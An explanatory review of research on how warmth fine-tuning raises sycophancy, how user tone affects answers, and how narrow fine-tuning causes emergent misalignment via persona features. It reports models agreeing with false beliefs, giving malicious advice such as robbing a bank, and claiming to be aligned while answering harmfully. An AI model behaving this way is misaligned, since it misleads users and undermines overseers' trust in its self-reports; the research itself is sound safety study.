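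A courteous model can still give wrong answers, and training it to be warmer may make this more likely. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

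The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised them by the following amounts on average:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question only | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |

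(The abstract gives a larger range of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models and conditions.)

In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), a user asked whether the moon landings were authentic. The original model answered yes and called the evidence overwhelming, while the warm model answered that there were many differing opinions.

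Brown and Levinson's account of politeness may explain why a language model would link warm wording with agreement. Contradicting someone threatens their positive face, or wish for approval, so people who want to seem friendly sometimes avoid it. A model trained on human conversation could learn that warm wording and agreement go together, and fine-tuning it on one could then strengthen the other.

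Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- **General damage.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on broad tests of knowledge and maths, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on one of them.
- **Weaker safeguards.** They refused harmful requests about as often as before.
- **Shorter answers.** Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
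- **Fine-tuning itself.** Three models fine-tuned on cold versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better.

The cold models are the most important control, but warm and cold replies differ in more than warmth. The warm replies also used informal wording and validated the user, and validation is close to agreement. The earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), described low scores on its warmth measure as a sign of more formal or distant communication. The results may therefore not apply to politeness that is deferential but not warm.

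Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the fine-tuning data are mostly to blame. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and fine-tuned three models with about 8 billion parameters. One version of each model learned from the original replies and another from warm rewrites. Averaging their results over the three models gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

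| Test | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −7 | −6 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −7 | −7 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −5 | −5 |

Training on the original replies reduced factual accuracy as much as training on the warm ones, so warmth does not explain the loss in these small models. But this does not fully rebut the 2026 study, in which models trained on cold replies did not get worse. The cold replies were also new text from GPT-4o, whereas the original replies probably came from older versions of ChatGPT and may have been worse training data. Shi and colleagues also used smaller models and about ten times as many conversations.

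Their own results include some evidence against warmth. In a second experiment, which used 4,803 examples that better matched the tests, warm training changed accuracy on the three tests above by at most 3 points. But it reduced honesty in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points, on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Models that learned to vary their tone by task did better on this test in every case. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the 23-point drop is probably real.

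The sycophancy test in the same study could hardly have detected a decline, because the models resisted the user's opinion in only about 4–6% of cases even before fine-tuning. The test therefore neither confirms nor rules out the largest effect in the 2026 study, which involved users with false beliefs.

Instructions about tone can affect a model's accuracy without any training, though not always for the worse. A system prompt with an instruction to be warm lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on TriviaQA from 73% to 62%. The same prompt lowered Llama's medical reasoning score from 43% to 22% but raised its maths score from 39% to 65%.

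Warmth probably makes some models less reliable in some situations, and poorly matched training data can have a similar effect. Steering a model away from toxicity may also make it more agreeable when the harmless side of each pair is respectful and positive, as in the pairs that GPT-4 wrote for DeStein. A toxicity score would not detect this change, so steered models should also be tested for accuracy when the user is wrong.

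### Does the user's tone affect the answer?

The effect of a user's tone on a model's answers differs by language and model. For *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, released as the PLUM dataset. The prompts range from friendly requests to insults such as "You probably do not even understand quantum entanglement, but explain it anyway." They sent the prompts to five models, either with no earlier conversation or after a polite or rude one. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by averaging eight automatic measures, including coherence, readability and toxicity.

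- In English, the tone of the prompt made no significant difference (p = 0.21), but the tone of the earlier conversation did (p = 0.02). Answers scored 0.03 higher after a polite conversation than after a rude one.
- In Spanish, the tone of the prompt mattered (p = 0.001), and blunt challenges scored 0.07 higher than friendly requests. The earlier conversation made no significant difference.
- In Hindi, neither had a significant effect.

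In English, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest with friendly prompts, while Llama 3 scored highest with blunt challenges. Mehta and colleagues recommend deferential prompts in Hindi, but their statistical test does not support this.

None of the eight measures tests whether an answer is true. The readability formula was designed for English, which makes comparisons between languages unreliable. The study is therefore reasonable evidence against a universal rule that politeness gets better answers, but it provides little evidence about whether a user's tone makes a model less safe.

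### Is a hostile style linked to wider misbehaviour?

Training a model to do one bad thing can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this **emergent misalignment**. In their best-known experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It still usually refused openly harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safeguards.

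Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on wrong advice has the same effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single area, such as health, law or car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features:

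1. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning.
2. They picked out 1,000 features, based on how much their activation had increased.
3. They steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.
4. They read the texts on which these ten were most active, to work out what each represented.

The researchers named the most effective feature "toxic persona". According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), it is active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The researchers limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, so the steering probably did not work just by making the model incoherent.

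This is good evidence that the feature influences misbehaviour in GPT-4o, but not that rude wording causes it. The training examples contained wrong advice rather than insults, and the researchers used "toxic" to describe a kind of character, not a score from a comment filter. They also chose the feature because it produced misaligned answers. To connect it with the toxicity directions from word pairs, someone would have to measure the angle between the feature and those directions and check whether steering with either has the same effects.

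Other work supports a link with hostile characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models and found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

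*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a small set of persona directions exists before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%.

However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently across training runs in only two of 12 open models, though GPT-4o also showed it. The models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early could prevent the misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* offers a rival explanation, in which fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart.

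#### Training a model to swear

The profanity experiment in *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* comes closer to testing whether style alone can cause wider misbehaviour. One model wrote short answers about Wikipedia topics, and a second added swearing without changing the facts. Two models then removed any rewrites with other problems, such as hostility towards the reader. Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the remaining 2,000 or so answers, then answered the questions from the original work on emergent misalignment.

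The automatic grader rated many of the answers as badly misaligned. But when the author read the 75 worst-rated answers, only ten were clearly malicious, two were selfish but not malicious, and the other 63 were neither. When offered a wish, the model once asked for an FBI file about a rock band, and the grader scored this answer 0. In another answer that scored 0, the model asked the user to track down a woman who had left, which is a real threat to her safety.

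The comparison model gave no malicious answers, so training on profanity seems to have caused some harmful behaviour. The author describes it as the behaviour of a person who swears a lot, unlike the cartoonish evil of models trained on insecure code. This fits the idea that the model adopts a character and takes on other traits that go with it. The effect could also be more local: once the model has written a swear word, a hostile continuation may become more likely, even if nothing else about the model has changed. The author proposed testing this second explanation by giving the original model the start of a profane answer and letting it continue.

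The evidence comes from only one small model, and one person made nearly all the judgements. The fine-tuned model was also less coherent, so some of its strange answers may have been incoherent rather than malicious.

Hostility may not be necessary either. Another forum post, *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, reports the effect after training on text that mentions excrement for no reason. The post suggests that this might count as breaking a social norm, but calls that explanation very vague. It also cites an experiment by Anders Woodruff in which training on aesthetic preferences also produced the effect. If unusual but harmless tastes can do this, rudeness may be only one of many styles that move a model away from its usual character.

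These models may not all be misaligned in the same way. megasilverfist's follow-up to the profanity experiment, *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, compared directions from several misaligned models and found that they formed distinct clusters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also found that models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can misbehave in quite different ways.

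A toxicity monitor is therefore of limited use after fine-tuning. A sudden rise in swearing or insults would be a good reason to examine a model more closely, but most of the swearing model's worst-rated answers were harmless, and bad advice need not sound hostile. Asking the model whether it is aligned is not a reliable alternative. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Some versions described themselves as misaligned, but others produced harmful answers while identifying as aligned AI systems.
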